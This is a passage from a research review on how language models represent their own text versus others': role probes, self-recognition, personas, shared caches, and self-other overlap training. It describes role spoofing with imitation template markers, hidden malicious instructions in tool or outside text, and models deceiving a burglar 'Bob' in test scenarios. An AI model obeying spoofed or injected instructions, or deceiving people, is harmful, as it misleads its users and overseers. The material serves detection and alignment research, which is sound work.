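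The slot might also stand for whoever is about to speak. Li and colleagues always end the prompt by opening an assistant turn, but *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes how to make a chat model write the user's next message by having it generate under the user's header. If a model about to write as the user called the user's earlier messages its own, its "self" would be the next speaker, not the assistant. This test could not change the mark on the earlier text, because the model processes that text before it reaches the next turn's header. The test could change the states where the reply begins, and also the model's answer.

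The main design includes no other agent, so the only outside sources are the user and the system. Both give instructions that the assistant is supposed to follow, so their closeness in the activations could mean "not mine" or "to be obeyed". A tool result would separate the two readings, since it comes from outside but the model should not take orders from it. Li and colleagues name agents as the natural next case. An agent's context mixes its own past actions with tool results and user input, and they predict that keeping these apart depends on the same mark.

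## Probes for who is speaking

Ye and colleagues train a linear probe at each layer of a model to predict a token's role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool result) from its activations. They then apply the probes to conversations whose labels are missing or wrong. Like the self-index experiments, this work tests for the source of a text, but here the two main clues to that source, the text's label and its style, can indicate different speakers.

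### The same web text under every label

Because label and style go together in real chats, Ye and colleagues train their probes on identical web text under each role's label. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4 and Dolma 3, two pretraining datasets. With one copy per role, this gives about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens. They exclude the label's own tokens from the training data, so the probe has to rely on how the label changes the activations of the text after it.

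Many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant's message, so the final answer always follows a reasoning block. A probe could then tell the reasoning from the answer by distance from the start of that block. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block before an assistant passage. For the other roles, they put matching filler at the start of the sequence to keep the positions comparable.

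For each token, the probe outputs a probability for every role. The paper calls the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the others "Userness", "Assistantness", "Toolness" and "Systemness". The score for a stretch of text is the average over its tokens.

Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it is accurate on held-out web text and also identifies the roles in real, correctly labelled conversations, which were not in its training data. Passing the second test shows that the probe generalises to dialogue. But the role labels match the writing style in these conversations, so a probe could pass by detecting either.

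### A gardening conversation with right, missing and wrong labels

To separate the two, Ye and colleagues used a harmless conversation with gpt-oss-20b. The user asks how to grow tomatoes, then whether a beginner in Austin, Texas, should grow them indoors or outdoors. Each time, the model writes some reasoning and then an answer. They ran this text through the model with its correct labels, with no labels, and with everything inside a single user message. These are the average scores at the middle layer:

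| Text | Scored as | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's answers | Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's messages | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |

In the last version, the reasoning scores only 2 percent as user text and the answers 1 percent, although both are labelled as user. Compared with using no labels, labelling everything as user raises the score of the user's own messages but hardly changes the scores of the other text.

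The gardening example is a single conversation, and its reasoning text is easy to recognise. That text begins "The user wants a concise yet informative answer", continues in clipped notes, and is about the user, in the third person, while the answers are about tomatoes. The training passages keep the subject constant across roles but this conversation doesn't, so some of what Ye and colleagues call style may be a difference in subject.

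They repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. The user messages came from two public datasets, and each model wrote its own replies. This time they put the wrong label, the tool's, around the whole conversation.

| Model | User text scored as user, under user label | The same, under tool label | Assistant text scored as assistant, under assistant label | The same, under tool label |
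|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The user score depends much more on the text than on its label. Changing the label from user to tool lowers the user score of the same text by only 3 to 12 points. Under the tool label, the assistant's text can score at most 2.5 percent as user, because its assistant and tool scores add up to at least 97.5 percent. Replacing the user's text with the assistant's under this label therefore lowers the user score by at least 73 points in every model.

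However, percentages understate the label's effect. In gpt-oss-20b, the fall from 99.7 to 87.6 percent lowers the odds that a text is the user's from about 330:1 to 7:1. These odds are calculated from averages, so they are only a rough guide, but the label clearly moves the probe's raw score, though rarely far enough to make another role the most probable.

### Why a probe trained only on labels responds to style

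The training copies of a passage differ only in their labels, so the probe learns the directions in which labels move the activations. It isn't trained to distinguish labels from anything else that moves activations in those directions. The passages are ordinary web text, which contains few chat-like questions and little analysis. If they had included plenty of both under every label, differences in style would have been noise, and training would have favoured a direction unaffected by style.

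Suppose a probe distinguishes two roles, reasoning and user, and its raw score s is a sum in which the reasoning label adds 1, the user label subtracts 1 and a reasoning-like style adds 3. Its probability for the reasoning role is 1 / (1 + e^−s).

| Text | Reasoning label | No label | User label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passage, no style effect | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning-like text | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

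The probe classifies every web passage by its label, as it was trained to do. It also classifies reasoning-like text as reasoning regardless of the label, because the model's activations for that text lie further along the same direction. The probe had no chance to learn this response to style, so the response comes from the model's activations.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate representations for text labelled as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. In a footnote, they narrow this to the claim that the representations have overlapping linear projections, and the evidence supports only this narrower claim. The label and the style shift the activations in partly the same direction, but another direction might still encode the label alone. A probe trained on many styles under every label might find it.

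The overlap suggests that the model's category is broader than the label. The direction seems to stand for something like "this is reasoning", which the model infers from whatever evidence it has, including position. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the context scores close to 100 percent as system text, and the score falls steadily as the text appears later. When Ye and colleagues inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly labelled, at token 100, it scored only about 5 percent as system text. The probe can't have learned this from its training data, where position had no connection with role.

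The scores are also related to behaviour. Ye and colleagues took 160 prompts in which the system message and the user's message gave conflicting instructions. The ratio of system to user scores, measured before the reply, predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length and 0.52 for a control with shuffled labels. The paper also presents an attack that succeeds more often when the inserted text scores higher for the role it imitates. These are correlations, and showing that the model relies on the probe's directions would require steering along them.

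### Style and markers as separate clues

Models use style partly because they learn from unlabelled text first. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) first trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations, 90 percent of which had no markers between messages. They then trained the models on fully labelled conversations, in which content and label always agreed. The models still relied on content to work out whose message they were answering, because content was enough to identify the speaker in that data.

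Besides style, a message's content and imitations of the template's markers can mislead a model. Edelman and colleagues asked large models whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In some conversations, the content suggested the wrong role. In others, the messages combined random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, with imitations of the template's markers in ordinary characters. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made errors on misleading content but failed on the imitation markers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made errors more often on misleading content than on the markers. The results depend on how the question is worded, so they don't give a fixed ranking of the models.

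Qwen3.5-27B answered correctly in every ordinary conversation and wrongly in every conversation with misleading content or imitations of Qwen's own markers. Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each problem. The copy trained on misleading content got all of those cases right but still failed every case with imitation markers, and the copy trained on imitation markers had the reverse result. This suggests that style and markers affect the model's answer through partly separate mechanisms, which counts against Ye and colleagues' stronger claim that a model can't distinguish sounding like a role from being in that role.

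### Retraining the probes on Qwen and Gemma

In October 2026, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* applied the web-text method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with one probe for each, at layers 20 and 16 respectively. Its AUROC values measure how well a probe's system score separates prompts with a malicious instruction hidden in outside material from 1,000 harmless prompts of the same format, not how accurately the probe tells roles apart. The score is averaged over up to 16 tokens of the outside material.

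| Hidden instructions compared with harmless prompts | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the model followed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Instructions the model did not follow | 0.631 | 0.757 |

On both models, outside text looks more like system text when the model goes on to obey it. This fits Ye and colleagues' account but is weak evidence for it. The malicious and harmless prompts differ in wording, and none of the paper's five detection methods uses the text alone, so we don't know how well a text-only baseline would do. Some of the successful instructions were also rewritten versions of failed ones, with added claims to authority, and those claims alone could raise the system score. These rewritten instructions make up 41 percent of the successes for Gemma but only 7 percent for Qwen, where the gap between the rows is larger, so they can't be the main explanation for Qwen. The paper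 calls its use of the system score exploratory. The outside text is in a user message, so it is neither labeled as system text nor actually from the system.

Edelman and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained their probes on whole artificial conversations filled with random tokens. The probes use the activations of all layers together to separate tool text from user and assistant text. They were tested on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using ordinary tool outputs and outputs containing text that imitated another speaker. The test included only imitations that the model had acted on at least once in eight runs. The probes caught more than 99 percent of these and flagged no ordinary outputs.

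Random tokens have no style, yet these probes respond to text that imitates a speaker, even when it does so through content alone. This strengthens the case that the overlap between label and style is in the model. Probes trained on single web passages, following Ye and colleagues' design, did worse, even though Edelman and colleagues chose the best of more than 100 versions for each model. Edelman and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of whole conversations, but their probes also learned from 86,650 different documents, compared with 250 for the web-passage probes, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

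The probes also picked up misattributions that the models' answers did not always show. When asked who had sent the text, both models correctly attributed ordinary tool outputs and misattributed the posing text every time, in agreement with the probe. When the tool output also told the model how to answer such questions, Gemma stopped misattributing the posing text and Qwen misattributed it in only 25 percent of cases, but the probe still flagged all of it.

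### Fixed style against conflicting style

Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs the role label in four models. This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that 13 of 25 models distinguish identical text by its role alone. Both gpt-oss models are in both groups.

Li and colleagues keep the style neutral to measure the effect of the label alone, while Ye and colleagues pair the label with the style of a different role to test which has the larger effect. In the made-up example above, the first design measures the gap of 2 between the reasoning and user labels, and the second tests whether that gap can outweigh a style effect of 3. Both findings can hold in one model. With neutral text, gpt-oss-120b identifies almost all messages under the assistant's label as its own, and no others. When its own replies appear under the tool's label, the probe still scores them 93 percent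 as assistant text.

Neither design includes text that sounds like a user but is labeled as the assistant's. Including it would show whether the label can make a model represent a message as its own even when the style suggests someone else wrote it.

The two methods also have different criteria for success. A role probe needs only some consistent difference between roles, which is not enough for a self-index. Li and colleagues found no self-index in Qwen3.5-27B, yet Edelman and colleagues' probes separate tool text from other text in that model almost perfectly. A model's activations can therefore distinguish between roles without representing the model's own role in a special way.

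## Telling its own text from another author's

To test whether a model recognises text it generated, researchers usually paste a passage into the user's message and ask the model who wrote it. The model can't rely on role labels, which Li and colleagues studied, because every passage has the user's label. In these experiments, the source of a passage is whoever composed it, regardless of its role label.

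Correctly identifying its own text doesn't prove that a model has a category for "mine". The text might sound familiar to the model, or sound like any chatbot's.

### Llama3-8b-Instruct against human writers

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested a small chat model from Meta on four datasets of human writing. For three of them, the model wrote summaries to compare with the human ones. CNN has a few short sentences per news story, XSUM has single-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and DOLLY has summaries and extracts of Wikipedia articles. For the fourth, SAD, the model continued the opening of a text such as a Reddit post or the EU AI Act. Each dataset supplied at least 1,000 texts.

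In the paired test, the model gets its own text and another author's and must pick the one it wrote. It judges each pair in both orders. In the individual test, it gets one text and answers yes or no. The score is the share of pairs in which "Yes" is more probable after the model's own text than after the other author's, so a model that always answers "No" could still score well. Chance is 50 percent in both tests. The prompts include the original article or opening and the writer's instructions.

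The model did well on pairs at first, partly because it used length as a clue: its texts were longer than the human ones in every dataset except DOLLY. Ackerman and Panickssery then trimmed every text to a fixed number of characters, so that neither length nor a broken-off ending would reveal the author. The model could still distinguish its texts from human ones, though mostly less well. It lost most or all of its ability to distinguish them from the texts of other chat models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that similar training makes chat models sound alike. That is plausible, but it also means that the model could be recognizing the style of chatbots in general.

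The individual test gave these scores against human writers, in percent:

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, without the article, opening or instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| DOLLY | 52.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 | 65.6 |

The chat model does slightly better than chance on every dataset except DOLLY. The last column shows that it doesn't always rely on style. On XSUM, where each text is a single sentence, the model picks the wrong author more often than not when it sees only that sentence, but the right one more often than not when it also sees the article. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the model also relies on what it would have chosen to report. On SAD, whose texts are about 400 tokens long, seeing the context makes no difference.

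The base model is the same network before chat training, and it fails to recognize its own texts in all four datasets. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned its own style during that training. They point out that the base model's answers in the paired test did depend on length, but it attributed the longer text to the other author, when the longer text was usually its own. Another explanation is that a base model is trained to continue text, and nothing in that training ties the "you" in a question to its own output. In that case it would fail even if it represented its style well.

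A model could also use predictability as a shortcut for recognizing its own text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, token by token, and a chat model usually predicts its own writing well. In SAD, the model's continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99 percent of pairs, so choosing the text with lower perplexity would nearly always have been correct. The model evidently didn't use this rule, since its choices had a correlation of at most 0.16 with perplexity across all datasets and authors, and in most comparisons the model was less accurate than the rule would have been.

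A model might also pick out its own text by judging quality. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of who had written it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) also reports that models use quality as a heuristic, and repeats its analysis on texts for which judging quality should be less useful. Ackerman and Panickssery have no comparable control.

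### A vector for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents the model's judgement of authorship. They started with 734 pairs of model and human texts that the model had judged confidently and correctly. They asked about each text again, offering two lettered answers such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it", and varied the wording and order. The model got both texts right in 290 pairs. They computed the direction as the average difference between the model's activations for its own texts and for the human texts, just before it answers.

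To keep the vector from encoding the answer's wording, the researchers built a nuisance direction from simple prompts asking for outputs such as "A", "Yes", "I" or "Someone". They then removed the vector's component along that direction. When they translated the remaining vector into tokens, one end gave words like "my" and "I", and the other gave "their" and "other".

However, they kept only the pairs that the model had judged correctly. In those pairs, the model's answer always matches the true author, so the vector could represent either "I wrote this" or "I am about to claim this". Their experiments support the second reading more strongly.

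Adding the vector at a middle layer made the model claim to have written essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. Removing the direction lowered the rate of claims from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, regardless of who wrote the text. The model became less willing to claim any text, but this doesn't show that it lost the ability to tell its own texts from others. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the direction only from the passage under judgement, the probability of the correct answer fell in 53 to 58 percent of trials, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the removal had no effect.

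Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector to every token of a passage but not to the answer position, a technique they call colouring. This made the model more likely to claim the passage as its own, and subtracting the vector made it less likely. The effect also appeared in the paired test, where the answer is only a number and neither option means "me". Later processing can therefore use the vector when it is present in the text's activations, although ordinary text seems to carry little of it.

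The effect is fairly specific. Adding the vector didn't change the model's answers to an unrelated yes-or-no question about names, though subtracting it strongly had a modest effect. One odd side effect was that, with enough subtraction, the model gave "Mn" instead of "Me" as the abbreviation for Maine.

The passages that most activate the vector are cheerful and conversational, and those that activate it least are rude or technical. Chat training rewards the first style and discourages the other. Self-written texts activate the vector slightly more than human ones in the base model too, but the activation correlates with the answer only in the chat model, at about 0.11 to 0.14 in absolute value. Both models seem to represent the style, and chat training seems to connect it with the claim "I wrote this". If so, the chat model has a category for claiming authorship, but it assigns texts to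 that category largely because their style is familiar.

### Machine-written, or written by this model?

A trained probe finds much more information about authorship than the model's answers reveal. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) averaged a model's activations over one- or two-sentence news summaries and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. With only the summary as input, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.992, while perplexity reached 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. Lowercasing the text, removing punctuation and matching lengths changed the probe's accuracy by less than half a point. Ardoin et al. did not train a text-only baseline.

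The probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B's summaries evidently detects machine-written text, not just Llama's own, although the researchers call the result self-recognition. They applied it to summaries by Ministral-3-8B, a model from another developer, while still reading the activations from Llama. It was 98.65 percent accurate on these summaries and 98.00 percent accurate on Llama's own. A probe for Llama's own text should have rejected Ministral's. The accuracy of a probe on Ministral's activations fell from 99.86 percent on Ministral's summaries to 80.89 percent on Llama's, so some of what it detects is particular to Ministral. The researchers don't report a probe trained to separate the two models' summaries, which would test self-recognition directly.

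G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, have better evidence that models respond differently to their own text in particular. They had five large chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then made each model read all five sets of answers. At every token, they measured the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is low when the model is confident about the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. Each of the five models had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Because this holds in every direction, it can't be due to one model writing unusually predictable text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such advantage for the chat version's text, and in chat models of about 2 billion parameters the effect was essentially absent.

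Lower entropy may only reflect familiarity, and the model's stated judgment of who wrote a text may not depend on it. G. and Lindsey showed this with prefills, which are openings that someone else writes into the assistant's reply. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, let it answer freely, and then replaced its stored representation of the request with that of a request to describe haggis. The model then reported that the opening of its own answer was a prefill. The part of the change in activations along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on this judgment, and the rest reproduced it fully. In this case, the model seems to compare a text with what it intended to write. It has no such intention for a passage pasted into a user message, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Ackerman and Panickssery's tests.

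### The librarian, the pirate and the Assistant

One model can write as many personas, so the author can be varied without changing the model. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, set by system prompts such as "You are a pirate". It then judged the summaries under each of these personas and under its default persona, the Assistant. This gives the average probability that the model answers "Me" for each combination of 23 judges and 22 authors.

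As the Assistant, the model recognises its own text much better than the 8-billion-parameter model does. It gives "Me" a probability of about 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. But it gives its base model's summaries about the same probability as its own. For summaries by personas, the probability ranges from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate. The same weights produced all the persona summaries, so "Me" is closer in meaning to "what the Assistant would write" than to "the output of this network".

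Three measurements on the 22 personas agree with this. One is how often the Assistant claims a persona's text. Another is the distance between the model's average activations under the persona's system prompt and under the Assistant's. The last is an entropy gap,

ΔH = H(Assistant reading the persona's text) − H(persona reading its own text),

which is large when the persona finds its text easy to predict and the Assistant doesn't. Claims correlate with distance at −0.88 and with the entropy gap at −0.81, and the gap correlates with distance at +0.66. The more a persona departs from the Assistant, the less its writing counts as the Assistant's own.

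Low entropy alone isn't enough for the model to identify a text as its own. It predicts famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, with high confidence, but correctly identifies them as not its own.

The pattern changes when another persona is the judge. Each persona gives "Me" a higher probability for its own text than any other judge does for that text, with an average of 0.78. But claims between personas are often one-sided. The pirate gives "Me" a probability of 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, while the dragon gives it only 0.30 for the pirate's. Similarly, the dragon gives it 0.96 for the poet's summaries, and the poet gives it 0.18 for the dragon's.

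If judges compared themselves with the true author, the entropy gap between judge and author should predict their claims. It does so for judges that resemble the Assistant, such as the professor (−0.81) and the librarian (−0.76), but not for distinctive ones such as the pirate. For those, a comparison with the Assistant works better:

advantage = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(judge reading the text).

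Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dragon's text has an entropy of 2.0 for the Assistant, 1.2 for the pirate and 1.0 for the dragon. The pirate would deny writing the text if it compared its entropy with the dragon's, which is 0.2 lower, but would claim it if it compared its entropy with the Assistant's, which is 0.8 higher. Now suppose the pirate's text has an entropy of 1.6 for the Assistant and 1.5 for the dragon. The dragon's advantage over the Assistant is only 0.1, so the dragon should mostly deny having written the text.

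G. interprets this as a likelihood-ratio test, in which the model compares how well its current persona and the Assistant explain the text. G. proposes that a persona prompt shifts the activations away from the Assistant's, so the Assistant is the only alternative the model can always access. The model has no similar access to the dragon while it is acting as the pirate.

To test whether the Assistant is special as a reference, G. replaced it with each of the other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best of 23 references. For judges that resemble the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd. The Assistant can't be the reference when it is also the judge, because its advantage over itself is always zero. The base model did not work as a substitute reference for Assistant-like judges.

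This is good evidence that the Assistant matters to distinctive personas, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The rankings use the absolute size of the correlation, so a reference that predicts claims in the wrong direction can also rank highly. One rule chooses between raw entropy and the advantage over the Assistant, depending on the judge's distance from the Assistant. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.47 with the claims of judges left out of the fitting. All of this evidence comes from one model and one kind of summary.

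G. also steered the model along a direction for entropy and recorded its verdicts on 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. Steering every token towards low entropy raised "Me" to about 0.99 for both kinds, and towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05. Steering only the tokens before the summary had a similar effect. But steering only the summary lowered "Me" in both directions, down to about 0.06 for the model's own texts. If the model simply marked the passage as its own, steering the passage should have worked best. No single probe direction that G. tried on the summaries correlated with the verdict above about 0.6, so the information seems spread over several features and the surrounding context.

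Which text the model treats as its own depends on the system prompt. When prompted to play a pirate, it claims text that sounds more like a pirate than like the Assistant, even if the text came from a dragon persona. The model could do all of this by comparing styles, without keeping any record of what it has written.

### Two copies with a shared memory

Writing style can't distinguish two copies of the same model. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies different goals and let one read the other's key-value cache, the vectors a model stores for each token it has read so that attention can use them later. Some multi-agent systems share caches in this way instead of exchanging text. The experiment mainly tests holder, meaning whether the model can tell which copy has which goal. Xu measured only behaviour and did not train a probe or examine the internal representations.

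Each copy reads a card that gives it a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as "highest reliability" for the receiver and "fastest delivery" for its partner. Both cards state a bystander's priority, and only the partner's card mentions a surcharge on Thursdays. The receiver then writes a short reflection and answers multiple-choice questions while attending to both caches. Xu ran 600 episodes with Qwen3-4B and 600 with Llama-3.1-8B.

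Xu placed the partner's cache in two ways that existing systems use. The cache either overlaps the receiver's own context, so that both cards occupy the same token positions, or comes directly before it. Moving the cache changes only the position information in the stored vectors. The table gives the share of answers in which the receiver named the partner's priority as the one it had received at the start.

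| How the partner's content arrives | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0% | 0% |
| Cache at the same positions | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache in front | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |

With either placement, the receiver gave the correct surcharge in every answer, so it always received the partner's information. If ownership had no influence, we would expect a rate of about half. Each priority belongs to the receiver as often as to the partner, so a model that chose between them by content alone would be wrong half the time. Both models seemed to choose by content. Qwen chose another priority over "lowest cost" in 78 to 90 percent of answers, whichever copy held it.

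Naming the partner in the cache did not stop Qwen from taking the partner's priority as its own. In separate episodes, Xu changed the partner's card from "You were assigned" to "Participant Lambda was assigned", and Qwen still made this mistake in 47.8 percent of answers, compared with 52.3 percent with the ordinary card. When the two cards gave the bystander different priorities, the receiver also followed the partner's card about half the time. So the receiver has a general problem keeping the two cards apart, not just when it answers about itself.

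Moving the cache to the front nearly solved the problem in Qwen but not in Llama. When asked which priority it was using now, however, Llama named the partner's in 49.5 percent of answers before the move and 5.8 percent after it. Llama can therefore name one priority as its current goal and another as the goal it received, which would be unexpected if it stored a single category of "my priority".

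The move doesn't seem to have helped the receiver sort the priorities by owner, because correct answers about the partner's priority fell from 17.3 to 12.8 percent in Qwen and from 41.0 to 31.5 percent in Llama. Both models also named the bystander's priority more often. After the move, the partner's priority had less influence on answers about anyone. When the cards also stated conflicting surcharges, the move reduced Qwen's wrong claims about the priority by 46 points but its use of the partner's surcharge by only 8, so the effect in Qwen wasn't a general preference for the receiver's own card.

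A signed text message worked far better. Neither model ever mistook the priority in the message for its own. Qwen correctly attributed it to the partner in 95.2 percent of answers, and Llama did so in 86.6 percent. The signature doesn't fully explain this, since Llama didn't misattribute unsigned messages either. Unlike the cache, a message comes after the receiver's card and contains a short reflection instead of the partner's full memory. Xu did not test a cache placed after the card, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

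Xu also linked the receiver to a copy of its own memory. Moving this copy to the front did not change the receiver's answers about its own priority, so repositioning alone does no damage. Xu also used the copy to check the receiver's reports, in runs where the partner's cache counted double. When asked whether another participant's memory had entered its own, Qwen answered yes in 96.1 percent of cases with the partner's cache, 93.9 percent with the copy of its own, and 1.1 percent with no link. In both models and both placements, the answers distinguished the partner's memory from the copy with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.57, so the receiver could report that something had changed but not whose memory it was reading.

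A mark for the model's own messages, like the one Li and colleagues describe, might not have prevented this confusion. Before the link opened, each copy replied with a note about its choice. If the model marks its own replies as "mine", both the partner's cache and the receiver's would contain that mark. To tell the copies apart, the receiver would need to represent which participant a memory belongs to. The activations might contain that information even though it doesn't affect the answers, and training a linear probe to distinguish the two cards by owner could test this.

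## Prompts about the model itself and prompts about others

To test whether a model's activations depend on whom a text is about, researchers compare its activations on text about the model with those on text about someone else. The two sets of text can't have identical wording, so a probe that separates their activations may be detecting only the differences in wording.

### Subtracting one average from another

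A common method starts with matched prompts, such as "You intend to steal the lamp" and "Bob intends to steal the lamp". Researchers record the activations at one layer and one token position, then compute

v = mean of h on self prompts − mean of h on other prompts.

Anything the two sets share cancels out. The difference v may include a representation of the subject, but also traces of the words "you" and "Bob", the difference between "intend" and "intends", and whatever the model associates with men called Bob. A probe along v could therefore separate new pairs perfectly even if the model encoded only the first word of each prompt.

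The difference between first-person and third-person pain sentences includes the effect of the pronoun. Subtracting the same difference for neutral sentences removes much of that effect. Suppose that, along some direction, the word "I" adds 1, a description of pain adds 3, and the two together add a further 2 because the pain is the speaker's own. A first-person pain sentence then scores 6 and a third-person one scores 3, a difference of 3. Neutral sentences score 1 in the first person and 0 in the third, a difference of 1. Subtracting 1 from 3 leaves 2, which is the part that depends on whose pain it is.

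Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, provide sentences for such a comparison. They extracted a pain direction from each of 25 open-weight models by subtracting the mean activation on control sentences, such as those about fear or harmless bodily sensations, from the mean activation on sentences about pain. Each sentence has a first-person and a third-person version, so the comparison tests who has the experience as well as what the experience is.

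*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) measures how much of the separation between first-person and third-person pain sentences comes from the pronouns alone in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Projections on the pain direction separate the two kinds of sentence with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. The AUROC is 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences, which differ in the same pronouns but describe no pain. When the projections of the matching controls are subtracted, first-person pain sentences project about twice as far as third-person ones.

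The pronoun therefore explains only a small part of the separation along this direction. It could explain far more along a direction fitted to separate "I" from "she", so 0.58 to 0.63 isn't a general estimate of what pronouns contribute. The models also received these sentences without a chat template, so "I" refers to an unnamed narrator, not the assistant.

Tagliabue and colleagues report that their direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering in the user. In a second experiment, Ferrara presented each of 20 insults and threats as addressed to the assistant, as something about to be said to a coworker, and as something the user's partner had said to the user. He then subtracted the scores of neutral requests in the same three framings. Harm to the assistant scored well above neutral in all three models, but it exceeded harm to both other targets at only 3 of 32 layers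 in Llama, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 15 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. In most later layers, harm to the others scored higher. The direction therefore carries information about the target but isn't specific to harm to the model. Descriptions of traits show even less sign of special treatment, as *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that models represent self-descriptions by the user or assistant mostly like descriptions of third parties.

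### Training a model to treat "you" and "Bob" alike

Two years earlier, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio had tried to reduce the difference between self and other instead of measuring it. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) defines self-other overlap as the similarity of a model's internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others in similar contexts. The idea comes from research on empathy, in which unusually altruistic people show more overlap in some brain responses to their own and others' distress. The researchers reasoned that a model might deceive others less if it processed their situation more like its own.

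In the test scenario, the model and a burglar called Bob are in a house, and both want to steal an expensive object. It is in one room, and a cheap object is in another. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with the cheap one.

The training prompts come in pairs built from three templates. In one, "you" have the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room "to yourself", while in its partner Bob has the goal and the suggestion goes "to Bob". The model processes both prompts, and training reduces the mean squared difference between their activations:

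loss = (1/n) × Σ (a_self,i − a_other,i)².

Here a is the n-dimensional output that the attention block at one chosen layer adds to the residual stream. The layer was 19 in Mistral-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-27B and 57 in CalmeRys-78B. The researchers trained five copies of each model and tested each copy on 250 versions of the burglar scenario, using rooms and objects that had not appeared in training.

They also averaged the squared difference over all the MLP layers to see whether the effect spread beyond the chosen layer. The last column of the table gives accuracy on a separate scenario, "Perspectives", in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places and the model must say where Bob thinks it is.

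| Model | Deceptive answers, before and after | MLP distance, before and after | Perspectives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 0.107 → 0.078 | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% → 9.4% | 0.527 → 0.527 | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% → 2.7% | 0.593 → 0.315 | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, stayed about the same for Mistral and fell by less than half a point out of ten for the two larger models.

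The often-quoted drop from 95.2 to 15.9 percent in Mistral comes from the workshop version of the paper, which used a different loss. To save computation, Carauleanu and colleagues minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's output predictions for the two prompts, and measured the activations only afterwards. The figure is therefore evidence about training the outputs, rather than the activations, to match. Both versions come from the same group, and no other group seems to have replicated the results.

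Transfer to other scenarios depended on the model. In a treasure hunt, both larger models gave deceptive answers nearly every time before training on activations and almost never afterward. Mistral still gave deceptive answers in 99.7 percent of cases after training. In an escape-room scenario, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8 to 59.2 percent.

### Removing a distinction or matching two kinds of prompt

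A smaller distance doesn't show that the model has stopped distinguishing itself from Bob. For example, the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a mean squared difference of 16. Halving both vectors lowers it to 4, but a linear probe can still separate them perfectly. In a vector of 4,096 dimensions, a difference of 4 in one coordinate and none elsewhere gives a mean of only 0.004, and a probe could still read that coordinate. The relevant test would be to train a self-other probe before and after the fine-tuning and check whether its held-out accuracy falls.

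The distance between prompts about the model itself and prompts about others also needs a baseline, such as the distance between prompts about Bob and prompts about Oliver. If training shrank both distances by the same factor, it would have made this kind of prompt more uniform without an effect specific to the self. Li and colleagues' distance ratios provide such a baseline for role labels.

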